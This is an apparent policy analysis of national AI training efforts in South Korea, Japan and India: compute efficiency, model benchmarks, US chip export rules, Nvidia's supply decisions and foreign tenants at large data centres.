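SK Telecom's training run took about 73 days. The company started with 1,024 H200 GPUs and increased the number to 1,536 after several days. At peak 8-bit speed, the GPUs could have done about 1.9×10^25 FLOP over the run. They achieved about 11 per cent of that, compared with the 30 per cent the 100-day formula assumes.

SK Telecom had expected an efficiency of 19 per cent, partly on the basis of DeepSeek's results. In the first tests the GPUs reached only 5 per cent, because the network in its cloud data centre was too slow for the traffic between the model's experts. The engineers almost tripled the speed by having the experts exchange data within groups of eight GPUs instead of 32. With 8-bit arithmetic and another software change, efficiency reached 15 per cent. Training was still too slow to meet the deadline, so SK Telecom added the extra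 512 GPUs. The overall figure of 11 per cent is lower than the test result, probably because of stoppages and the slower final stages, when the model trained on longer texts.

The second model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run of about 70 days on 512 B200s, with 8.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. That comes to 1.6×10^24 FLOP, or 12 per cent of what the GPUs could have done at peak speed. This percentage is barely higher than the first model's, but the B200 is much faster than the GPU used before, so SK Telecom did four-fifths as much computation with a third of the GPU-days.

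Some of the lost efficiency was deliberate. To save memory, the GPUs recalculated the forward pass during the backward pass instead of storing its results. This adds about a third to the arithmetic, which the standard formula doesn't include.

If other teams reach only 12 per cent utilisation on their first large clusters, Noetra's 27,500 Rubin GPUs will need about 100 days to repeat Grok 4's training run, compared with 40 days at 30 per cent. At 12 per cent, AM Intelligence's 9,000 Rubin GPUs in India will need ten months, longer than the nine months Epoch AI considers sensible.

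### How Motif trained a better model with less

Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters but activates only 13.2 billion for each token. Motif pretrained it on about 12.5 trillion tokens, according to *Motif 3* (2026). That comes to 9.9×10^23 FLOP, half the compute used for A.X K1. At SK Telecom's 12 per cent efficiency, Motif's 768 B200s could have finished pretraining in about four weeks. Computing for the model cost about $15 million in total, enough for roughly 200 days on those GPUs at $4 per GPU-hour, so most of the money probably went on experiments and later training.

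Motif had worked up to this size in stages. *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 2.6 billion parameters and lists 25 contributors. A model with 12.7 billion parameters followed in November 2025, described in *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025), and Motif 3 came out in July 2026.

About 70 per cent of Motif's pretraining data came from Nemotron, a free collection from Nvidia, and Motif used it again in later training. The $15 million doesn't include what Nvidia spent on making that data. Nemotron was also the largest source of English web text for SK Telecom's A.X K2. The competition's independence rules excluded Naver for using two Chinese encoders but let Motif train mostly on an American company's data. Relying on Nemotron is a milder form of dependence, since Motif keeps the data it has downloaded even if Nvidia stops publishing more.

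Motif built its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), which can treat common phrases as single tokens. Korean text takes about 31 per cent fewer tokens than with OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer, which reduces the compute needed to train and run a model on Korean.

### How the Korean models compare with the leaders

SK Telecom compared A.X K2 with six open-weight models, five Chinese and one from Nvidia. The table gives the best score among the six for each benchmark.

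| Benchmark | Subject | A.X K2 | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | 97.1 | 96.7 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| KMMLU-Pro | Korean professional knowledge | 80.5 | 78.8 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| CLIcK | Korean language and culture | 91.6 | 89.6 (DeepSeek-V4 Flash) |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 85.6 | 91.1 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 36.0 | 65.9 (Kimi K2.6) |
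| BrowseComp, up to ten searches | Finding obscure facts online | 9.3 | 29.1 (GLM-5.1) |

A.X K2 also scored 35 out of 42, the gold medal threshold, on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is much weaker at long tasks with software tools. Its GPQA score is 94 per cent of Kimi K2.6's, but its Terminal Bench score is only 55 per cent of Kimi K2.6's, so whether a Korean model meets the 95 per cent target depends heavily on the test.

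A.X K2 improved on A.X K1 despite using less compute. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was 27.8, up from 8.3. SK Telecom credits better data, and it also included more software engineering and tool use in the training mix.

Motif 3 is closer to the leaders. It ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in August, ahead of the best American open-weight models, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Models from the three teams still in the competition scored 10 to 16 points lower than Motif 3. Kan and colleagues note that a ten-point gap has almost always meant a large jump in ability, like the one between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

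These comparisons were out of date by December. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of Kimi K2.6, had released Kimi K3 by the start of September, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger closed models. Motif 3 is a good open-weight model by the standards of mid-2026, but it has almost certainly fallen further behind the best closed models since then.

LG expects to need much larger models. Its research co-head, Lim Woo-hyung, said small models alone could not close the gap with the big foreign companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*). LG's larger model had the lowest index score of the four. Lim described this as a stage the company had to go through.

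### Japan's models from GENIAC and SoftBank

METI's GENIAC programme subsidised the computing for several of Japan's largest training runs in 2024. The AI company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo-100B from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2×10^24 FLOP. The National Institute of Informatics trained LLM-jp-3 172B on about 2.1 trillion tokens. All 172 billion parameters are active, so training took about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, slightly more than A.X K1.

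Both models were designed to be good at Japanese. Preferred Networks found PLaMo-100B competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, and the institute reported that LLM-jp-3 172B outperformed GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was more than a year old by then, and neither result showed that a Japanese model was near the frontier in general ability.

SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI subsidiary, has a model with about 460 billion parameters, which SoftBank wanted mainly as a basis for Sarashina mini, a commercial model with 70 billion parameters. The larger model matches the size of Sarashina2-8x70B, which SB Intuitions made by copying parts of its own 70-billion-parameter model to form eight experts and then training further. The company had trained that original model from scratch on 2.1 trillion tokens, using about 8.8×10^23 FLOP.

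Preferred Networks also turned to smaller models. It developed its PLaMo 3 series, which goes up to 31 billion parameters, with a state research institute. Other companies with GENIAC support adapt existing models. The online retailer Rakuten, for example, built its model, which has about 700 billion parameters, on open-source work. Adaptation is sensible if the aim is a good Japanese product at low cost, but it gives a team little practice at keeping a long pretraining run going.

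Noetra's first model, due by March 2027, will be a better test. At 12 per cent efficiency, 100 days on SoftBank's B200 SuperPOD would supply about 1.9×10^25 FLOP, nearly nine times as much as was used to train LLM-jp-3 172B. Noetra is a new organization, although its shareholders can lend it experienced people.

### India's models and the shortage of Indian-language text

Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, has trained India's strongest documented models from scratch. Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, released in 2026, are mixture-of-experts models trained on about 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively. Sarvam 105B activates about 10.3 billion parameters per token and took roughly 7.4×10^23 FLOP to train. An earlier Sarvam model, Sarvam-M, was an adaptation of a model from the French company Mistral.

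Sarvam 105B scored 78.7 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85.6 for A.X K2. Sarvam reports that the model won about 90 per cent of head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages against models of a similar size. Those comparisons did not include the best closed models. Sarvam 105B handles all 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

At A.X K1's speed per GPU, these two pretraining runs would take about 1.3 million of the roughly 18 million GPU-hours in Sarvam's public grant. Sarvam also builds speech and vision models and needed GPUs for experiments, data preparation and reinforcement learning. The cluster failures that Nvidia described probably wasted some of the remaining time, or the GPUs may have arrived late. The government also plans to take a stake in Sarvam.

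BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has aimed for models with up to a trillion parameters, but those it has published are far smaller. Its first, PARAM-1, has 2.9 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on Hindi and English. Param2 has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active per token, and covers English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026).

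Models devoted to a single Indian language are smaller still. Agaram, a 2.5-billion-parameter model, is built primarily for Tamil, which has around 80 million speakers. Its developers searched in October 2026 and found no larger publicly available model of this kind trained from scratch.

Part of the problem is a shortage of text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia found natural text scarce in many Indian languages when it prepared its own model, so it used Google's open-weight Gemma 4 to translate English documents, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens in twelve languages and 327 billion in ten more. Translated text can teach a model grammar and general knowledge, but translated American web pages won't contain much about Indian courts, farming or local politics.

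### The largest documented runs

The table applies the formula for pretraining to each model. It leaves out reinforcement learning and failed or experimental runs.

| Model | Country | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 172B | Japan | 172 | 2.1 | 2.2×10^24 | 0.4% |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 33 | 10 | 2.0×10^24 | 0.4% |
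| A.X K2 | South Korea | 33 | 8.2 | 1.6×10^24 | 0.3% |
| PLaMo-100B | Japan | 100 | 2 | 1.2×10^24 | 0.2% |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | 13.2 | 12.5 | 9.9×10^23 | 0.2% |
| Sarashina2-70B | Japan | 70 | 2.1 | 8.8×10^23 | 0.2% |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 10.3 | 12 | 7.4×10^23 | 0.1% |

The three countries' models differ much more in capability than in training compute. Motif 3 used less than half the compute of LLM-jp-3 172B but is far more capable, because it came out a year and a half later, has a sparser design, was trained on six times as many tokens and had much more post-training.

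DeepSeek-V3, which persuaded many people in early 2025 that a small lab could approach the frontier, took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP to train. A.X K1's training run used 60 per cent as much compute. South Korean teams have shown that they can design a modern model and train it stably at that scale, and Sarvam's results suggest that at least one Indian team can too.

### Moving to a run hundreds of times larger

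Larger clusters have more frequent hardware failures. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per GPU, a run on 1,536 GPUs would stop about every 33 hours, and one on Noetra's 27,500 would stop about every two hours. A small team can restart a run by hand once a day, but a larger cluster needs software that detects a faulty GPU, replaces it and resumes from recently saved work within minutes. Few engineers outside the big labs have built such systems.

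Some training problems also appear only at scale. In small experiments, SK Telecom got promising results from a technique in which every second layer of the model uses only nearby text. The technique became unreliable in larger trials, so the company left it out of A.X K1. Motif had repeated trouble with its router, which assigns each token to experts. In the early layers, the router sometimes sent too many tokens to a few experts and too few to the rest. Motif fixed this by copying the settings of a neighbouring layer that was working properly.

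Mistakes like these are affordable on a few hundred GPUs, but losing a week on 27,500 Rubin GPUs would cost about $18 million at $4 per GPU-hour, which is more than Motif spent on its whole model.

With more compute, data would also become a tighter limit. SK Telecom collected 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but had enough compute to train on only about half of them. If it used as much compute as Grok 4's training did for a single pass through all the tokens, the model would need about 5 trillion active parameters, 150 times as many as A.X K2. In practice, a developer would repeat the best data, generate more of it and use much of the compute for reinforcement learning.

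The local teams have less experience with large-scale reinforcement learning than with other stages of training. SK Telecom used roughly 100,000 prompts for A.X K2, with 16 attempts at each, and only part of this training involved software tools. The company attributes the model's low scores on long tasks largely to these limits. Rewards also collapsed during training because the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the model rounded 8-bit numbers differently. Pretraining would not have revealed this problem, which engineers fixed by making the two formats match.

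Motif went further in training its model to use tools. It first trained seven specialist models, including one that practiced command-line tasks of up to 100 steps and an hour each. The seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful examples instead. Motif then trained the final model to combine the specialists' skills. But a frontier lab needs far more of these tasks, and far more varied ones, with a reliable way to grade each, and a country can't get those by buying more GPUs.

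A team could learn much of this by scaling up in stages, as Motif did. South Korea already has the hardware for the next stage. At 12 per cent efficiency, NHN Cloud's 4,080 B200s could do 1.9×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly ten times A.X K1's compute. Instead, the ministry is giving the three remaining teams about 1,000 B200s each for the second half of 2026, at a cost of around ₩40 billion per team. A six-month run on all of one team's B200s would still use less than 2 per cent of Grok 4's compute.

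The people who gain this experience may also leave. South Korea and India have been losing more AI workers to other countries than they attract, according to LinkedIn data in Stanford University's AI Index. American labs can offer higher pay and far larger clusters. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may have to move abroad to find money and GPUs now that its public support has ended. Someone in the industry told Nam that any frontier project should build on the existing competition, since companies have already put so much into it. If the government built only on the three surviving teams, it would leave out Motif, which has done the most with the fewest GPUs.

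## Dependence on American chips and foreign tenants

Even a local team with enough experience and a large enough cluster could lose a training run if the US government blocked the next shipment of GPUs, Nvidia served other customers first, or a foreign tenant already held the lease. As of late 2026, no American rule stops Japan, South Korea or India from buying a frontier-sized cluster, although Washington could impose one quickly. Tenants are the more immediate obstacle in South Korea and India, where American companies plan to use much of the capacity at the largest sites themselves.

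### How American the programmes are

The broadest data come from the CNAS index, which covered 185 projects worldwide in June 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. Infrastructure accounts for 59 per cent of the projects, models for 32 per cent and data for 9 per cent.

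Nvidia supplies GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, or about 49 of 109. The true share is probably higher, because some entries don't name a chip. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, which could mean countries are becoming more independent or only disclosing less.

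Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment in the CNAS index. This comparison is weak because CNAS adds together government plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. Counting Noetra at its maximum of ¥1 trillion, for example, gives a figure about two and a half times what METI has made available so far. The index is better evidence of who supplies these projects than of how much each country has built.

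### What American export rules allow

The United States can regulate Nvidia's GPUs even though a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them, because its export rules also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these rules and issued a new one that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips reach China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also restores older licence requirements for three groups of countries, including those under American arms embargoes.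 Japan, South Korea and India are in none of these groups, so their companies can buy Nvidia's Rubin chips without a licence for each order, although a particular buyer may still need one because of who it is or what it plans to do.

The table compares this rule with two earlier proposals that never took effect.

| Rule | Japan and South Korea | India |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025, never enforced | Exempt from most limits | Limits on the country and on each approved company |
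| Draft of February 2026, withdrawn in March | Conditions on large orders | The same conditions |
| Rule of November 2026, in force | No licence for ordinary purchases | No licence for ordinary purchases |

India's position has been the least secure. The Bureau of Industry and Security had eased its general controls on the country, removing it from three restricted groups in 2011 and moving it to a favoured one in 2018, citing its status as a "Major Defense Partner" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners*, 2018). But when the Biden administration listed the places it would exempt from most limits on AI chips, it included Japan and South Korea and left out India (JD Supra).

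Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, set out how many AI chips India could have bought under the AI Diffusion Rule. Ordinary licences would have covered the equivalent of 50,000 H100s in total until 2027, or 100,000 if India signed an agreement with the United States. A company with special authorization could have installed up to 320,000 by 2027 if it met American security standards and kept Chinese suppliers out. Sahu and Rao thought no company would get this authorization without assurances between the two governments.

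Those limits would have affected the clusters that Indian companies now plan. AM Intelligence's 9,000 Rubins are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, more than India's whole basic allowance. Yotta's 50,000 Rubins are equivalent to about 440,000 H100s, more than even the limit for an authorized company.

The withdrawn draft would have treated allies more strictly than the Biden rule did. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), exporters would have needed American permission for virtually every shipment of AI chips. Freifeld (2026) reported that for orders of 200,000 chips or more, the Commerce Department considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. A longer version of Freifeld's story added that foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances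 from their government. Noetra's 27,500 Rubins would have fallen under the requirement for government assurances, and GS's first phase at Donghae, with room for 235,000, under the requirement for investment or security guarantees.

The department withdrew the draft after about two weeks and gave no reason. In a joint statement in February 2026, India and the United States had also promised to "significantly increase trade" in GPUs and other data centre goods (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The statement gives no quantities and doesn't guarantee India any exemption.

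None of the three countries can count on the present rule lasting as long as it takes to build a data centre. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the licence list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule themselves, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Even a foreign government in close contact with export officials may therefore get little warning.

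The licence requirement for the five listed countries exempts companies headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipments. If the US government added India to the list on the same terms, Google could keep sending chips to its Indian sites while Yotta waited for a licence.

### The ban on Chinese tenants

One part of the November rule already applies everywhere, including Japan, South Korea and India. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At the 8-bit speeds used for the 100-day formula, that is about 760 H100s, 330 B200s or 86 Rubins (little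 more than one rack).

The control also covers chips after delivery. If a data centre buys GPUs for a local customer and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. This could matter in Japan. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent was using Nvidia GPUs through Datasection, a Tokyo company.

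By late November, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning companies that rent out GPUs against taking Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). Chinese technology companies are among the few outside the United States that could rent hundreds of megawatts of computing capacity. Without them, the owner of a large site in South Korea or India relies more on American tenants, who can then bargain for better terms.

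BIS could use the same approach to restrict other uses of installed chips, such as training above a certain size. It has not proposed this for Japanese, South Korean or Indian developers. Such a rule would be hard to enforce against a friendly government that already had the chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch, so Washington would have to threaten future shipments, software support or trade, and a training run already under way would probably finish.

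### How Nvidia chooses among its customers

When GPUs are scarce, Nvidia decides who gets them first, so permission to buy them doesn't guarantee delivery. The largest national orders are small for Nvidia. It reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, up 110 per cent from a year earlier. At the $150,000 per Rubin that Yotta expects to pay, Noetra's whole cluster would cost about $4.1 billion, or three and a half days of those sales.

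Nvidia still has a commercial reason to look after national programmes, which are much less likely than its largest customers to replace its products. Kan and colleagues expect OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of new data centre capacity, because selling access to the best models earns the most per GPU. They argue that Nvidia could end up with only two customers that matter, or perhaps seven if the big cloud companies count. All seven except SpaceX are trying to develop their own chips.

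Nvidia also benefits if good models become cheap and widely available. A company that can download a strong model for free needs GPUs to run it, while a company that buys access from Anthropic leaves the choice of chip to Anthropic. Kan and colleagues use this to explain Nvidia's enthusiasm for open-weight models as well as for sovereign AI.

This motive makes a cut-off by Nvidia unlikely, but it gives the company little reason to help any one country reach the frontier. Nvidia sells as many GPUs by supplying 25,000 to each of ten countries as by supplying 250,000 to one, and it gains more customers. In a shortage, it could delay a national order by six months without losing the buyer, because the main alternatives, from AMD, Google and Amazon, are also American and switching to them would require software changes.

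### What South Korea and Japan could withhold

South Korea's best bargaining asset is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung made around four-fifths of the world's supply in 2025, and the American company Micron made most of the rest. Without Korean memory, Nvidia couldn't build nearly as many Rubin chips as it plans to.

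Kan and colleagues suspect that South Korea is already using this advantage. They believe Nvidia has probably secured favourable prices and large volumes of high-bandwidth memory for 2027, as well as a long-term supply of another kind of memory for its servers, although they caution that the final terms could differ. SK would in effect be giving Nvidia cheaper memory in exchange for closer access to its chips. This could benefit the national AI programme at the expense of SK Hynix's other shareholders.

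Japan's strength is further back in the supply chain. Japanese companies make about 90% of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits. Tokyo Electron makes a similar share of the machines that apply and develop it. TSMC would have trouble making any advanced chip if Japan withheld these products.

A Japanese embargo would also stop production of the GPUs Japan wants to buy. South Korea has the same problem with memory, and its economy depends heavily on memory sales. Both countries rely on the United States for defence, so a complete embargo by either is hard to imagine except in response to an extreme American measure.

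Japan tried a milder measure in July 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix found other supplies and kept their factories running, and the South Korean government paid companies to develop substitutes. Japan had lifted the controls by 2023. A country can use this kind of leverage only a few times before its customers start to replace it as a supplier.

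Memory chips and chipmaking materials therefore protect South Korea and Japan against a sudden end to all GPU exports. They would do less against a narrow condition on those exports, such as a requirement to report large training runs, because retaliating would hurt both countries far more than complying. India has no comparable product. Its large market and its engineers matter to American companies, but it can't quickly halt GPU production.

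### Chips designed at home

Domestic accelerators would reduce dependence on Nvidia, but none of the three countries has one ready for a frontier training run. South Korea is the furthest along. FuriosaAI received the first 4,000 mass-produced units of its RNGD chip, which it designed for inference, from TSMC in January 2026. Each has a peak 8-bit speed of about 0.5×10^15 FLOP per second, so the batch is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

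Rebellions, which belongs to SK Telecom's group in the national model competition, has a newer chip that is about as fast as one H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. Samsung manufactures it, so more of the production is in South Korea. Kan and colleagues judge that both companies are still behind Nvidia and AMD in deployment, software and availability. A Korean hospital or ministry could run a finished model on these chips well before a developer could train a large one on them.

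In Japan, Preferred Networks designed the MN-Core processor and used fewer than 200 in a supercomputer in 2020. Rapidus, a chipmaker with heavy state support, aims to begin mass production of very advanced chips in 2027 and could eventually manufacture Japanese designs domestically. But for the successor to Fugaku, Japan's flagship supercomputer, the research institute Riken chose a Fujitsu CPU and Nvidia GPUs. That machine is due around 2030, so even Japan's main public computing project will probably need American accelerators for years.

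India is at an earlier stage. In early 2025, Vaishnaw expected the country to have its own GPU within three to five years. A first version, in 2028 or later, would still need software, customers and several rounds of improvement before anyone would trust it with a long training run.

American export rules can also restrict chips designed at home. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the designer can show otherwise, and the November rule makes that harder to show for designers in countries that face a licence requirement. Japanese, South Korean and Indian designers avoid the stricter treatment for now, but if Washington added India to those countries, an Indian GPU made in Taiwan could face the same controls as an imported Nvidia one.

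### Where American companies will use the capacity

The table lists the main projects involving American companies, excluding their ordinary cloud regions. The announcements vary widely in detail, and several are preliminary.

| Location | American company and local partner | Capacity | Status | Who would decide its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulsan, South Korea | Amazon with SK | 103 MW by 2029 | Construction began in 2025 | Amazon |
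| Pohang and the southwest of South Korea | OpenAI with Samsung and SK | 20 MW at first | Agreements in October 2025 | Not disclosed |
| South Korea, site not announced | Anthropic with SK Telecom | Gigawatt scale | Preliminary agreement in July 2026 | Anthropic, for what it rents |
| Visakhapatnam, India | Google with Adani and Airtel | About 1 GW | Announced in October 2025 | Google |
| Tata data centres, India | OpenAI with Tata Consultancy Services | 100 MW, with an option for 1 GW | Agreement in February 2026 | OpenAI, for what it rents |
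| Yotta's B300 cluster, India | Nvidia with Yotta | Part of 20,736 GPUs | Four-year agreement in February 2026 | Nvidia, for its share |

Some of these sites could support very large training runs. Amazon's Ulsan site could hold about 20,000 Nvidia Rubins, which could do 9×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly twice Grok 4's training compute. A gigawatt of Rubins at Visakhapatnam could do about ten times as much, though Google would probably install many of its own chips there. The Visakhapatnam site would be more than eight times the size of Yotta's planned D4 in Delhi. The first frontier training run in India may well be one that Google plans in California, and the Indian government would have no claim on the model.

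Amazon will run its part of Ulsan as a cloud service, so a Korean developer could rent time there. But Amazon would set the price and decide how many GPUs one customer could have at once. The OpenAI sites in South Korea are small by comparison. At 20 MW, they could hold about 3,900 Rubins. If all of those chips were in one place, they could supply roughly a third of Grok 4's training compute in 100 days.

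In Japan, most American capacity is in cloud regions around Tokyo and Osaka. In early 2024, Amazon planned to spend ¥2.26 trillion on its Japanese cloud business by 2027, more than twice Noetra's maximum public funding. SoftBank has a joint venture with OpenAI that sells AI services to Japanese companies, and those services could use part of SoftBank's Sakai data centre.

Noetra's cluster has no announced American tenant. Foreign control over it is therefore strongest before the GPUs arrive, when Washington or Nvidia could delay them. After that, the power to stop or redirect a run would lie with METI and Noetra's shareholders, and METI could use it by withholding the next year's money. South Korea's government has similar authority over the GPUs it bought for its own use, but those clusters are small. At Donghae, control will depend on the lease GS signs. In India, the owner of a private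 cluster could turn down a frontier developer simply because another customer offered more.

### Getting capacity back from a tenant

How easily a government could take over capacity depends on who owns the chips. If a local company owns the GPUs and rents them out by the hour, the government only has to take over the hours a tenant has rented. If the tenant instead rented an empty hall and brought its own GPUs, cancelling the lease recovers only the building and its electricity. The government would still have to buy a cluster and wait for Nvidia to deliver it. Where an American company owns the whole site, as Google will at much of Visakhapatnam, the government would have to negotiate for access or seize the property.

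Seizure would be expensive even if domestic law allowed it. The free trade agreement between South Korea and the United States requires compensation for expropriated investments and lets American investors take South Korea to international arbitration. A lab that lost the GPUs serving its customers could claim much more than the rent. The US government would probably object, and BIS could impose licence requirements that would hurt the next Korean project.

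Paying a tenant to move is more realistic for a modest training run. Repeating Grok 4's training would cost about $106 million in time on Rubin GPUs. Even if the tenant wanted five times that to give up its GPUs for a few months, the total would be small next to these programmes' budgets. A run that needed all of Donghae's first phase would be harder to arrange, since few tenants could move that much work elsewhere.

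Governments can get much better terms before construction, while a developer still needs permits, land and a connection to the grid. They could require the owner to reserve part of the site for national use and let the tenant use it when the government doesn't need it. A tenth of Donghae's first phase would hold about 23,500 Rubin GPUs. If they were all on one network, a Korean lab could repeat Grok 4's training in 47 days, or do 3×10^27 FLOP in a little over nine months. The contract would have to specify the network and the notice period, because GPUs in scattered racks, or available only on two years' notice, would be much less useful.

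METI's cloud subsidies already carry conditions, but reserving capacity for a frontier training run would mean favouring one large user over many small ones. The builder would also want to be paid for keeping that capacity available, since tenants pay less for GPUs they may have to give up.

### Why the large sites need tenants

The case for foreign tenants is mainly financial. At $4 per GPU-hour, renting the 235,000 Rubin GPUs that Donghae's first phase could hold would cost about $8.2 billion a year, far more than the budget of South Korea's national model competition. Demand is even weaker in India, where most of the national compute pool has been idle.

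A bank is much more willing to finance a gigawatt site if Google or Anthropic has agreed to pay for it for ten years. Without such a tenant, the country may get a much smaller site, or none. Even a site full of American work gives the country power lines, cooling systems and people who know how to run a large cluster, and local developers may be able to rent any capacity the tenant doesn't use.

This argument is strongest where power is plentiful. Where the grid can support only one large data centre before 2030, an American tenant could take the connection that a national cluster would have used. Donghae has surplus electricity today, but GS plans to use 2.4 GW there eventually, and other industries may want the rest.

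Leases also last longer than chips stay competitive. A tenant that moves into Donghae in 2029 will probably want to replace its GPUs in the early 2030s, and it may need new permits or more power to do so. That would give the South Korean government another chance to ask for a reserved share without breaking a contract or taking anyone's hardware.
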